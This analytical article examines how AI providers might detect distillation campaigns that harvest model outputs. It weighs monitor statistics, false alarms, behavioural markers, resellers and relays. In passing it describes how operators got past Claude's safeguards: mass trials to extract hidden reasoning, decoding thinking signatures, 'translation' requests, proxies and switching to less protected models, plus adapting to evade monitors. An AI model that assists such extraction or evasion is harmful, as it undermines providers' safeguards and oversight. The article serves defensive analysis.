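| Legitimate benchmark run | Alarm in 79–80% of weeks | Alarm in 2–7% of weeks |

The breadth of the subject matter makes a large difference in this table, and the sender's purpose makes almost none.

Khilar had expected the score T to work because training sets cover a topic without repetition, while legitimate groups tend to repeat themselves. But when the campaign sent exact repeats, detection fell only from 79% to 73%. Math questions written by people also set off the monitor more often than machine-generated ones, in 94% of weeks against 79%. The monitor was responding to many accounts asking about a topic that was rare in the rest of the traffic.

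The distinction still failed in the later weeks. Benchmark runs from ten accounts triggered the three versions in 87–100% of weeks, and runs from three accounts triggered them in 34–93%. A small university group that runs a benchmark from a few students' accounts could therefore face an investigation for evaluating a model.

How strongly an alarm points to distillation depends on what else could have caused it. In the later weeks, alarms were about 50 times more common with the math campaign than without it, which would make an alarm strong evidence if ordinary chat were the only alternative. But a math benchmark run is about as likely to trigger an alarm as the campaign is. WildChat doesn't show how often a provider's business customers run benchmarks from several accounts, but they probably do so more often than people chatting with ChatGPT.

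Benchmark runs are one form of benign coordination, in which unrelated or legitimate accounts ask similar things at the same time. Khilar's other examples are a homework deadline, which sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. The standing instructions of coding agents could have a similar effect. Each week some legitimate group will be the most coordinated, and a campaign has to score higher than those groups normally do to stand out.

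Khilar defines the benign-coordination barrier, for a false-alarm rate α, as the score that the most distinctive legitimate group exceeds in only a fraction α of weeks. The monitor detects a campaign exactly when the campaign scores above the barrier. A provider can measure the barrier from its own legitimate traffic without having seen a campaign, but it has to keep measuring because coordination among legitimate users can change. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in real weeks with the strongest one left after shuffling requests across accounts. The ratio of the first to the second rose from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later ones, so legitimate users of the same service had become noticeably more coordinated within about a year.

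Switching from content to timing does not remove the problem. A follow-up paper, Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), uses only the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. Suppose a program runs eight workers across 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request. About eight accounts will be busy at any moment, although which eight keeps changing. Khilar captures this with a ratio:

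R = (variance of the total number of requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for each account)

R is about 1 for independent accounts and falls below 1 when accounts take turns, one becoming busy as another goes quiet. But a company that spreads one queue of jobs over several accounts produces the same pattern. Khilar included such a company in the tests because it looks exactly like a campaign. Timing can show that accounts share software but, as Khilar puts it, "not why" they share it.

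### When a legitimate group matches the campaign exactly

Khilar also proves a limit on how well any monitor can detect a campaign from queries alone, however good its encoder or statistics. Suppose that in a week without a campaign, a legitimate group whose requests follow exactly the same pattern as the campaign's appears with probability π, independently of the rest of the week's traffic. Then a test with a false-alarm rate of at most α detects the campaign with probability at most α/π.

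The proof is short. The test cannot tell the legitimate group from the campaign, so it must fire equally often on both. Every alarm on the legitimate group is a false one, which gives

α ≥ π × P(alarm | legitimate group present) = π × P(alarm | campaign present)

Dividing by π gives the bound.

If α = 1% and π = 10%, then in 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the matching group appears in about 100, and the provider can allow ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 100 weeks, the test flags the group only 10% of the time it appears, so it also catches the campaign at most 10% of the time. To catch 90% of such campaigns, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 9% of weeks, all from flagging the legitimate group. If the matching group appears in 1% of weeks or fewer, the bound is 100% or more and doesn't limit detection.

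An exact match is a strong assumption. A benchmark run may differ from a campaign in how often it recurs or how it words its instructions, and a monitor can use those differences. Operators who forward real users' requests may come closest to a match. To do better than the bound, a provider needs information that differs between the two groups, such as who pays for the accounts, or must intervene and observe how each group reacts.

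When the match is close but imperfect, the provider can still detect a persistent campaign by waiting. If weekly scores are independent, the best sequential test, which adds up evidence week by week, needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how far the distribution of scores in campaign weeks differs from that in ordinary weeks. For α = 1%, the numerator is about 4.6. If D were 0.5, the test would take about nine weeks, and if D were 0.05, it would take almost two years. A laboratory could have finished training its student long before then. A practical version of the test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm ever at 1%, took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign.

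### What the false-positive rates measure

Liu and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.3% and Khilar's 2% count different things. Liu and colleagues drew their legitimate test windows at random from the same collections as the reference traffic. Random drawing breaks up any group that was working on the same problem and removes changes over time, so their rate mostly measures how often chance alone sets off the alarm.

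Khilar kept each account's requests together and tested them in the week people sent them, so the data still reflected homework deadlines, company scripts and new trends. The false-alarm rate is the share of tests without a campaign in which these things, or chance, set off an alarm. When Khilar ran an MMD test like Liu and colleagues' on whole weeks of WildChat traffic, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 11.6%. Khilar's basic version had a rate of 0.7% on the same weeks.

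Khilar, who developed the competing method, ran that comparison using smaller reference batches and a simpler similarity function than the original MMD test. Still, the two MMD results are compatible, because a test can be very reliable on shuffled traffic and much less reliable on traffic from real weeks.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the rate is per window or per week. A service with three million requests a day would fill 2,000 windows of 1,500 requests, so a 0.3% rate per window would mean six false alarms a day. A weekly test with a 2% rate would raise about one a year, although each would flag a whole group of accounts. Small weekly rates also add up. In Khilar's later weeks, a quarter of the simulated runs without a campaign produced at least one alarm within 16 weeks.

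Because campaigns are rare, a provider setting an alarm needs to know what share of legitimate customers it would flag, and neither rate measures that. Khilar's paper on timing cites one provider's claim that its classifiers for banning distillation accounts have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is a share of legitimate accounts, a provider with a million of them could wrongly ban up to 1,000.

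A provider's measured false-positive rate is also only as reliable as its knowledge of which accounts are legitimate. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, found no public dataset of real misuse with reliable labels and so simulated one, including the late and partly wrong labels that a provider's safety team would have. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the same detector scored 0.993 against the simulation's true labels and 0.313 against the labels the team would have, so the lower score mostly reflected the quality of the labels. In practice, wrong labels could also make a detector look better than it is. A provider that counts every ban as correct until a customer wins an appeal would report a low false-positive rate even if most wrongly banned customers gave up.

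### When campaign accounts are rare

In Khilar's successful tests, campaign accounts made up 14–50% of a small population. The share at a real provider would be far lower, for example 0.05% if 50 of 100,000 accounts belonged to a campaign. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, in populations of 1,000 and 2,500 accounts, no version of the monitor caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near its target.

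Anthropic reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if they had all belonged to one campaign and been active in the same week, they would have made up more than 2.5% of its active accounts only if it had fewer than 960,000 in total.

The monitor failed because it picked the wrong accounts. In populations of up to 10,000, the campaign's accounts still scored above the threshold when Khilar tested them directly, but the monitor instead selected legitimate groups that were more strongly coordinated. A version that scores up to 20 candidate groups found 93–100% of campaigns in these larger populations, but only with a threshold chosen in hindsight. With a threshold that a provider could have set in practice, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%, and about a quarter to a half of the accounts it flagged were legitimate.

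Splitting customers into smaller batches would not help. A random split leaves the average share of campaign accounts unchanged and scatters the campaign across the batches. In 352 tests with one campaign account in each batch, every detector failed.

It is also uncertain how well the results would apply to a provider's own logs. WildChat records people chatting, whereas campaigns and large customers mostly use programs that send requests through an API. An internet address is a crude substitute for an account, because a whole office can share the same address. The barrier may well be higher for API traffic, which contains the labelling jobs, nightly tests and coding agents that make legitimate accounts look alike. Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, made the work easier to check by publishing the code and a list of 184 predictions, of which 74 failed, but the later test covers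 only 17 weeks of one log. Khilar also found, as did Liu and colleagues, that operators can lower a monitor's detection rate by adapting to it, though the student usually learns somewhat less as a result.

The monitor did much better when it started with some of the campaign's accounts. Khilar gave it 30% of them, as if payment or network records had already connected them, and had it add the accounts whose requests had shifted most nearly in the same direction. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, this recovered 96–100% of the campaign, although Khilar again set the threshold in hindsight and gave the monitor the campaign's size. The method would presumably find the rest of a benchmark team's accounts just as easily from a few members, so it helps only if the provider has good reason to suspect the starting accounts.

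## Weighing the behaviour of accounts

To find accounts worth investigating, a provider can examine how customers behave as well as what they ask about. Anthropic described such behaviour in its February post about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added cases in September. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than nine times as many as the three campaigns described in February combined. Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed indicators for providers in their joint advisory.

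All of these observations come from the accusers. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the agencies' allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An investigator who accepts the observations still has to ask which legitimate customers show each marker and which of the four questions that marker helps to answer.

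### Hours, volume and subscriptions

According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, one of the agencies' indicators is use that continues day and night, without idle periods or normal human variation. Because people sleep, such use suggests that a program is running or that several people share the account, but it does not show what the program is for. Labelling jobs and coding agents also run all night, even on cheap personal plans. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes customers who keep agents running around the clock on $20-a-month subscriptions priced for two or three hours of use a day.

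An operator can also avoid this marker. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A program that sends ten requests at a time and waits a minute for the answers could complete one account's daily share in about an hour and a half and leave the account idle until the next day.

The volume of queries from each account is also a poor guide. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory describes thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as "far exceeding legitimate use". A retailer sorting two million reviews would exceed most of that range. eSecurity Planet cautions that large business workloads produce some of the same signals, so volume alone cannot establish malicious activity.

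When a campaign uses many accounts, each account may not look busy. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to the electronics company Xiaomi, more than 1,500 accounts sent about 400,000 requests over 20 days, or roughly 13 a day per account, which is fewer than many office workers send.

The agencies also advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. An operator has a queue of work waiting and may expect a ban, so it has reason to use up each subscription quickly. But a programmer who switches from a rival service may arrive with several agents already set up, and a researcher may subscribe for one month to run one experiment. Some customers upgrade because they have reached the limit of a smaller plan. The provider can recognise these upgrades from earlier use, but it has no such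 history for a new customer.

Another indicator is an unusual ratio of subscription use to API use. A subscription offers a capped amount of use for a flat fee, while API customers generally pay for what they use, so heavy users can save money by subscribing. NSA, CISA and FBI say in an advisory that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. According to SecureWorld, the advisory singles out StepFun, a Shanghai AI company, for pooling employees' accounts and spreading sessions evenly among them. Such a pool might use as much as a large business does, with little or no API use.

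But no single ratio is normal for every customer. A design firm whose staff all have subscriptions may never use the API, while a software company may use little else. Sharing is also hard to recognise. Fingerprint's *Account sharing*, a page from a company that sells device-recognition software, acknowledges that a household with several devices looks much like a shared account and that counting devices produces false positives. A small business that shares one login among its staff may be breaking the provider's terms, but that isn't evidence that it is building training data.

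### Signs that accounts work together

Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software distributes requests across accounts, and suggested that the aims were to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection. Only avoiding detection is suspicious, because a company that spreads one queue of jobs over several accounts also wants speed and reliability, and its traffic can look the same.

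Unrelated customers can also become active at the same time. Many programs start scheduled jobs on the hour, and after an outage thousands of them retry at once. Timing is stronger evidence when the same accounts take turns for weeks, but even then it shows only that they share software or an operator.

Shared payment is better evidence that accounts belong together, because strangers seldom pay with the same card. Companies and universities do pay for dozens of accounts this way, which is unremarkable when the accounts are registered to the organisation, so the provider also needs to look at the names on the accounts. Forty accounts in unrelated personal names on one card need an explanation, though a reseller may have bought them.

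The advisory, as SecureWorld describes it, also counts accounts with merely similar registration and payment details. This is weaker evidence, because cards from the same issuer often begin with the same digits and colleagues' email addresses usually follow one format.

Operators can avoid shared details by giving each account a separate identity. The first pool in the Alibaba campaign, nearly 5,000 accounts, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Moonshot's accounts in the February case were of several types and used different access routes, which Anthropic says made the coordination harder to detect. A lack of shared details is therefore weak evidence that accounts are independent.

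Anthropic says that the requests from Alibaba's operators had one common feature, a fixed prompt that their software inserted into each one. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before its answer. The operators saved the results and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Thousands of accounts that send identical text almost certainly share something, usually a program such as a coding agent or a benchmark script. An app that customers connect to their own accounts will also send text written by its developer from all of them. A provider can identify many of these programs by searching for the text in published software, but this won't identify private tools.

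The request in the fixed text is more informative than its repetition. But a request to put the reasoning in tags is not suspicious in itself, because programmers often ask a model to tag its reasoning and its answer separately so that their software can display only the answer. The provider sees the same request whether the customer discards the reasoning or trains a model on it.

### Requests for reasoning and grades

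Requests for reasoning are more direct evidence that someone is building training data. But a teacher preparing worked solutions, or a bank that has to explain its decisions, might ask for step-by-step explanations much like those DeepSeek requested.

Far fewer customers need Claude's actual hidden reasoning, rather than an explanation written for them. Anthropic describes one operator that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the operator built a larger campaign on those that worked. Another operator asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

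A safety tester might also try 12,000 techniques, so the trial alone would not have distinguished the operator from a legitimate researcher. But the operator then used a working technique for mass collection, whereas a tester would have reason to repeat it a few times and report it. If a provider waits for this difference to appear, it will lose some reasoning traces, but banning the account during the trial may shut out a researcher who was about to report the weakness.

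Anthropic also describes a more technical method, which exploits the "thinking signature" that Claude returns instead of its raw reasoning. The API uses this signature to look up the reasoning in later requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. A program that resumes a saved conversation may have an innocent reason to send an old signature, but it is hard to think of one, apart from safety testing, for asking Claude to write out what the signature stands for. Thousands of such requests from one account are strong evidence that it is collecting Claude's reasoning and getting around a restriction. This sign may stop being useful, however, because Anthropic is introducing new defences and operators are likely to move on to other methods.

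Grading against a rubric, or marking scheme, as DeepSeek had Claude do, is much more common among legitimate customers. Anthropic says Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data. It also says Zhipu had Claude grade answers from another American laboratory's model, which a business choosing between two suppliers might also do.

The text that a customer submits can help separate these cases. A company testing its chatbot submits the chatbot's replies, whereas Zhipu sent captured reasoning traces back to Claude to be cleaned. This cleaning accounted for most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over ten days in June, so a detector designed only to find the original collection would have missed most of the campaign's traffic. A provider that has kept its records can check whether submitted passages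 came from its own model. A match is not conclusive, though, because developers often ask Claude to review its own earlier work.

Accounts used in a campaign may also be used for ordinary work. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure, and NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its own software development. If a monitor measures the share of an account's requests that are for reasoning or grades, this other work lowers that share.

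### Changes over time

A provider can detect several markers only by comparing an account's present behaviour with its past. One is a sudden change in identifying data, such as the network address, the device or the program that sends the requests. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists "automated request metadata sanitization" among the techniques in the advisory. Software that does this removes identifying details before a request reaches the provider. An account's identifying data could change abruptly when its operator switches that software on or moves the account to a new proxy.

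It could also change because its owner bought a laptop, went abroad or turned on a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location. Fingerprint's *Multi-accounting* warns that privacy settings in the Firefox and Brave browsers can make one device look like many "without implying abuse on its own". Fingerprint sells tools for catching people with multiple accounts, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem. Missing data is weak evidence too. The advisory says that third-party aggregators, services that give access to several companies' models, automatically obscure their users' details. Those details would be missing for every customer of such a service.

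Work that moves to other accounts after a ban is a stronger marker. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly shifted to a second. The agencies report that operators had automated this with software that switches routes when a provider blocks one. A legitimate business may also have a backup route, perhaps through a cloud platform, and its software may switch to it after a ban as it would after any other failure. But an ordinary business has no reason to keep thousands of spare accounts under false identities.

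In smaller cases, a provider has to be careful about what it infers from ban evasion. A graduate student who is wrongly banned halfway through an experiment might open a new account and send the remaining prompts. This usually breaks the terms, so it bears on whether the use was permitted, but it does not confirm the suspicion that led to the ban.

If the same work continues after a move from old accounts to new ones, it can link the two pools, but it does not show that everyone using them works for one organisation. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were using the same proxy services.

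The last published marker is a quick switch to a new model. When Anthropic released one during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to SecureWorld, the agencies read this as evidence that MiniMax was monitoring the provider and had its infrastructure ready. The same could be true of any company that sells coding software. Developers of coding agents often change the default model on release day, which moves thousands of users at once, and evaluators hurry to publish scores.

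The marker would be more specific if an account sent the new model the same set of prompts it had sent the old one, which would suggest that the customer wants the new model's answers for an existing collection. Benchmark runs also repeat prompts across models, but they normally stop after the last question.

Operators may also move to an older model. Zhipu first tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. It then switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival laboratory's model, which Zhipu's employees judged to be less well protected. Legitimate security researchers whose questions Fable refuses have the same reason to switch.

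Comparing such changes with a laboratory's own releases could help identify an operator, but only if the dates are reliable. The NSA, CISA and the FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies' stated period or their list of student models must therefore be incomplete or wrong.

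### The markers compared

The last column shows which of the four questions each marker bears on: training data, permission, organisation or state direction.

| Marker | Reported by or seen in | Legitimate customers who show it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock | The agencies' indicators | Labelling jobs; coding agents; shared office logins | Permission, if a personal plan bars automated use; training data only weakly |
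| New subscription at maximum use | The agencies' indicators | Programmers changing provider; one-month experiments; upgrades | Permission, weakly |
| Unusual ratio of subscription to API use | The agencies' indicators | Firms that only buy subscriptions; heavy users saving money | Permission, through account sharing |
| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek | Companies with one queue of jobs; scheduled tests; retries after an outage | Organisation: suggests shared software or a common operator |
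| Shared payment | DeepSeek | Companies, universities and other groups with one payer | Organisation: links accounts to a payer, who may be a reseller |
| One fixed prompt across many accounts | Alibaba | Users of the same coding agent or app; benchmark teams | Organisation, by linking accounts; training data if the prompt asks for reusable reasoning |
| Requests for reasoning | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Teachers; businesses that must explain decisions; academic researchers; safety testers | Training data; also permission when the request tries to recover hidden reasoning |
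| Grading by rubric | DeepSeek, Zhipu | Software teams; businesses comparing suppliers | Training data, weakly |
| Sudden change in identifying data | The agencies' indicators | Travellers; VPN and privacy-browser users; firms changing networks | Permission, through concealment, but weakly |
| Work moving to new accounts after a ban | Alibaba and February's proxy networks | Wrongly banned customers; firms with a backup route | Permission; organisation, by linking old and new accounts |
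| Quick switch to a new model | MiniMax | Coding-tool users; benchmark teams; software companies | Training data, weakly; organisation when it matches a laboratory's schedule |

None of the markers has an entry for state direction.

### From a marker to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an account belongs to a campaign after the provider has observed a marker. It is simplest to write with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

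odds after the marker = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and 50 of them belong to a campaign. If a test flags all 50 and 0.3% of the legitimate accounts, it flags about 300 legitimate accounts, so only 50 of the 350 flagged accounts, or about 14%, belong to the campaign. If the test flags 1% of legitimate accounts instead, it flags about 1,000 of them, and the campaign's share of flagged accounts falls to about 5%.

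Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds that an account belongs to the campaign are 50 to 99,950, or about 1 to 2,000. The test is positive for 100% of campaign accounts and 0.3% of legitimate ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 333. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of one in seven.

Now suppose the provider checks the 350 flagged accounts for a marker found in 60% of campaign accounts and 3% of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. If the marker is independent of the test, it will appear in 30 of the 50 campaign accounts and nine of the 300 legitimate ones. Of these 39 accounts, 77% belong to the campaign, but nine still belong to innocent customers, and the check misses the 20 campaign accounts that lack the marker.

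The result depends heavily on how rare campaigns are and how often the test gives a false positive. Every row of the table below assumes that the test catches the whole campaign and that the further marker has a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Campaign accounts per 100,000 | Legitimate accounts the test flags | Flags that are right | Right when the further marker is also present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 33% | 91% |
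| 50 | 0.3% | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2% | 25% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. No provider has published measured likelihood ratios for the markers, and a provider that tried to measure them could count a marker only in the campaigns it had caught. If it had caught most of them because their accounts shared a payment card, shared cards would seem more typical of campaigns than they are. Campaigns that used separate cards would remain undetected, and the provider would count their accounts as legitimate.

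### Markers that share a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the markers are independent within each group, meaning among campaign accounts and again among legitimate ones. In general, the rule for a test A followed by a marker B is

odds after A and B = odds before × [P(A | campaign) / P(A | legitimate)] × [P(B | A, campaign) / P(B | A, legitimate)]

P(B | A, legitimate) is the probability that a legitimate account shows B once the test has flagged it. That probability can be much higher than the one for legitimate accounts in general.

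Suppose that most of the 300 legitimate accounts run coding agents, and that B is use around the clock. Half of those 300 might run day and night, even if only 3% of all legitimate accounts do. If 60% of the campaign's accounts do so too, the marker appears in 30 campaign accounts and 150 legitimate ones. The share of flags that are correct then rises only from 14% to 17%. A provider that multiplied the odds by 20, the ratio of 60% to 3%, would put that share at 77%, when five in six of the flagged accounts would be legitimate.

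Several of the published markers overlap in this way. Software that distributes work over a pool of accounts can produce synchronised timing, round-the-clock use and an automatic move to new accounts after a ban, so all three may follow from how the customer has arranged its programs. An aggregator can likewise explain both missing identifying data and frequent switching between models. In the Alibaba case, the fixed prompt was the request for reasoning, so an investigator should count the two as one marker. If the provider recognises the campaign in a new pool by the same prompt, only the move is new evidence.

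Counting the same fact once for every account is a worse mistake. Suppose a template is twice as common in campaigns as in legitimate use, and 50 accounts send it because they run the same program. If the provider treats them as 50 independent observations, it multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. But it has learned only that the group uses this template, so it should multiply the odds by about two.

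When accounts are clearly linked, it makes more sense to judge them as a group. The base rate is then the share of such groups that belong to campaigns. If a provider has 200 groups of accounts that each share a payer, and one group is a campaign, the starting probability is 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% for a single account in the earlier example. A further marker with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise it to about 9%. A mistake also does more harm, because wrongly banning the group could cut off a whole company or university department.

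### Hidden use, open use and the state

Requests from a company or university that openly collects training data can show most of the same markers as hidden use. The company or university may run programs all night with one fixed prompt, ask for full reasoning and grade the results. Signs of a false or changing identity best distinguish hidden use, such as supposedly unrelated accounts with one payer or a ready supply of new accounts after a ban. Disposable email addresses and virtual cards strengthen the case when thousands of accounts use them, though any one of those accounts might belong to someone who values privacy.

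Evidence that a customer is hiding their identity does not show what they are doing, so investigators also need evidence of data collection, such as repeated attempts to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. These two signs are less likely to share an innocent cause than, for example, synchronised timing and round-the-clock use. They can still mislead when a reseller's accounts mix one customer's data collection with other people's ordinary requests.

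Few observations bear on a state's role, because a private company has its own reasons to save money on subscriptions, keep spare accounts and move quickly to a better model. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents government awareness as an inference and gives no direct evidence of state direction. Johnson (2026), in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, describes the practice as tacitly encouraged, but not directed, by Beijing.

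The most political behaviour in the February cases came from DeepSeek's accounts, which asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. The requests suggest that the student model has to satisfy Chinese censorship. Private companies in China have to satisfy it too, so the requests help show that the developer operates in the Chinese market but are little evidence that the state ordered the collection.

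## Traffic that mixes real users with data collection

Judging an account by its behaviour assumes that one customer is behind it, which is often wrong. A reseller sells many people access to a model through its own accounts, and a relay forwards its own users' live requests to another company's model. In both cases, an ordinary user may write the request while another party saves the answer as training data. A laboratory can also buy saved conversations without sending the provider any requests.

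### Resellers with many kinds of customer

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so many people there reach it through resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". Qian (2026), who studied this market for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that the customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists, companies and smaller resellers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes the services as giving startups and other professional users more reliable access.

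The customer's software sends each request to the reseller's server, which forwards it through one of the reseller's accounts and passes the answer back. Both the customer and the reseller can keep the answer. The provider sees the request, the reseller's account and the reseller's network address. If the reseller spreads its customers' requests across many accounts, one account's traffic may include a student's homework, a programmer's broken code and part of a laboratory's training set.

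A laboratory that buys access through a reseller still has to send its own prompts, so the provider may recognise a repeated template or a request for reasoning. A reseller that saves its customers' conversations collects data without changing their requests, so the requests contain no sign of the collection.

Resellers' low prices suggest that some have another source of income. Qian reports a usual price of one yuan, roughly 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of use, and puts the discount at 70–90%. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that resale only attracts customers and that the profit comes from saved conversations. But a low price is weak evidence that a reseller sells conversations, because resellers can also cut costs by splitting a flat-rate subscription among customers, paying with stolen cards or supplying a cheaper model than the one advertised.

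Qian says that systematic collection and sale of the logs "remains unverified". Two later accounts, Uren's (2026) Lawfare column *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, rely on Qian's research but present the sales as fact. The second does warn that the research rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. An investigator should count all three accounts as one source.

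The evidence that researchers use resellers is better. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these (23%) used at least one "shadow API", their term for a service that sells access on its own credentials, gets around regional limits and does not document how it reaches the model. They also searched for the same services in other published code, and found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, of which 116 were peer-reviewed.

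The 23% comes from a small sample. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers worked in places such as China where access is restricted, so the share is probably lower elsewhere. These researchers publish their work, but a provider cannot use the papers to recognise them because it has no accounts in their names.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether three of the services supplied the models they advertised. They sent each service a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. In 11 of 24 tests, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two services, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. When the researchers tried fingerprinting on models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

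Because of substitution, some people who pay for an American model never appear in its provider's logs, and a laboratory buying a reseller's "Claude" conversations may get another model's answers. However, the study did not test Claude, and a drop in quality does not prove substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam through Google and about 37% through the three services, but fingerprinting identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The cause of the drop is therefore unknown, though Qian cites it as evidence of model swapping.

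### Relays that keep the answers

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these requests and answers. The requests reached Anthropic from accounts under false identities.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged between five and six requests per day, too few to be flagged for heavy use. Checks for repetitive prompts would also be likely to miss them, because different people had written the questions for their own reasons. A legitimate app could produce the same pattern of requests, so the bound on query-only monitoring is most restrictive in this situation.

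A company can also forward requests without collecting data. If it were short of computing power, it might forward its customers' requests to keep its service running and never save an answer. That would deceive the customers and break Anthropic's access rules, but it would not be distillation. The stronger evidence of distillation in Moonshot's case is Anthropic's account that Moonshot then used the saved exchanges to recover Claude's hidden reasoning for training. Recovering it required new requests to Claude, which no ordinary Kimi customer would have sent.

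The relay may have been a small part of Moonshot's activity. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July 2026, and the 300,000 requests forwarded over ten days are about 1.3% of that. However, Anthropic describes those ten days as one instance and gives no total for forwarded requests.

DeepSeek's alleged relay was more selective. Its software marked customers when it found text showing that they were using an outside coding program, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July but does not say how many of them were forwarded. These requests would look to the provider much like those of any programmer using the same tools, and a reseller that served only programmers would produce a similar mixture.

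Anthropic does not explain how it learned about the marking, which would have happened on DeepSeek's servers, or how it established that Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers. Press coverage has not explained either point. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports both relays as allegations. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not respond to a request made outside business hours.

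A customer could test for a relay by fingerprinting the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with resellers. But if a company forwards only some requests, the test may miss them. A match with Claude also would not prove that the company was forwarding requests, because a model trained on Claude's answers may resemble Claude even when it runs on its developer's own machines.

Anthropic says that Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data, so the customers never saw Claude's answers. A replay gives a provider slightly more evidence than a live relay does. A live relay has to send each request while a customer is waiting, so its traffic follows the customers' working day, whereas a replay can run at any hour. Replayed conversations may also contain earlier answers from another model, although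 a programmer who switches to Claude halfway through a task can send those too.

Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract developers whose sessions it could use. Xiaomi extended the trial, and most of the traffic to Claude began just as it was ending. Because free trials are a common way to launch a model, the timing is equally consistent with Xiaomi planning the collection from the start and with it noticing afterwards how useful the sessions were.

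The forwarded and replayed requests included people's names, email addresses and company data. One Moonshot customer was an engineer whose requests exposed working passwords from several large Chinese companies, and another was a user Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military. Such details identify the person who wrote a request but are weak evidence about the company that forwarded it, so an investigator who confuses the two could attribute a customer's work to that company.

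### Conversations bought from someone else

When a laboratory buys stored conversations, the requests come from people using an app or a routing service, which passes requests on to a choice of models. The user reads the answer, the app or service keeps a copy, and the laboratory may receive it months later. The model's provider sees only the original exchange.

Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. It says the conversations came from people who had used Claude through apps or routing services that logged what they wrote. This is a specific allegation about a trade that Qian could not verify in May, but it comes from the injured party, and Anthropic gives neither the number of conversations nor the vendors' names.

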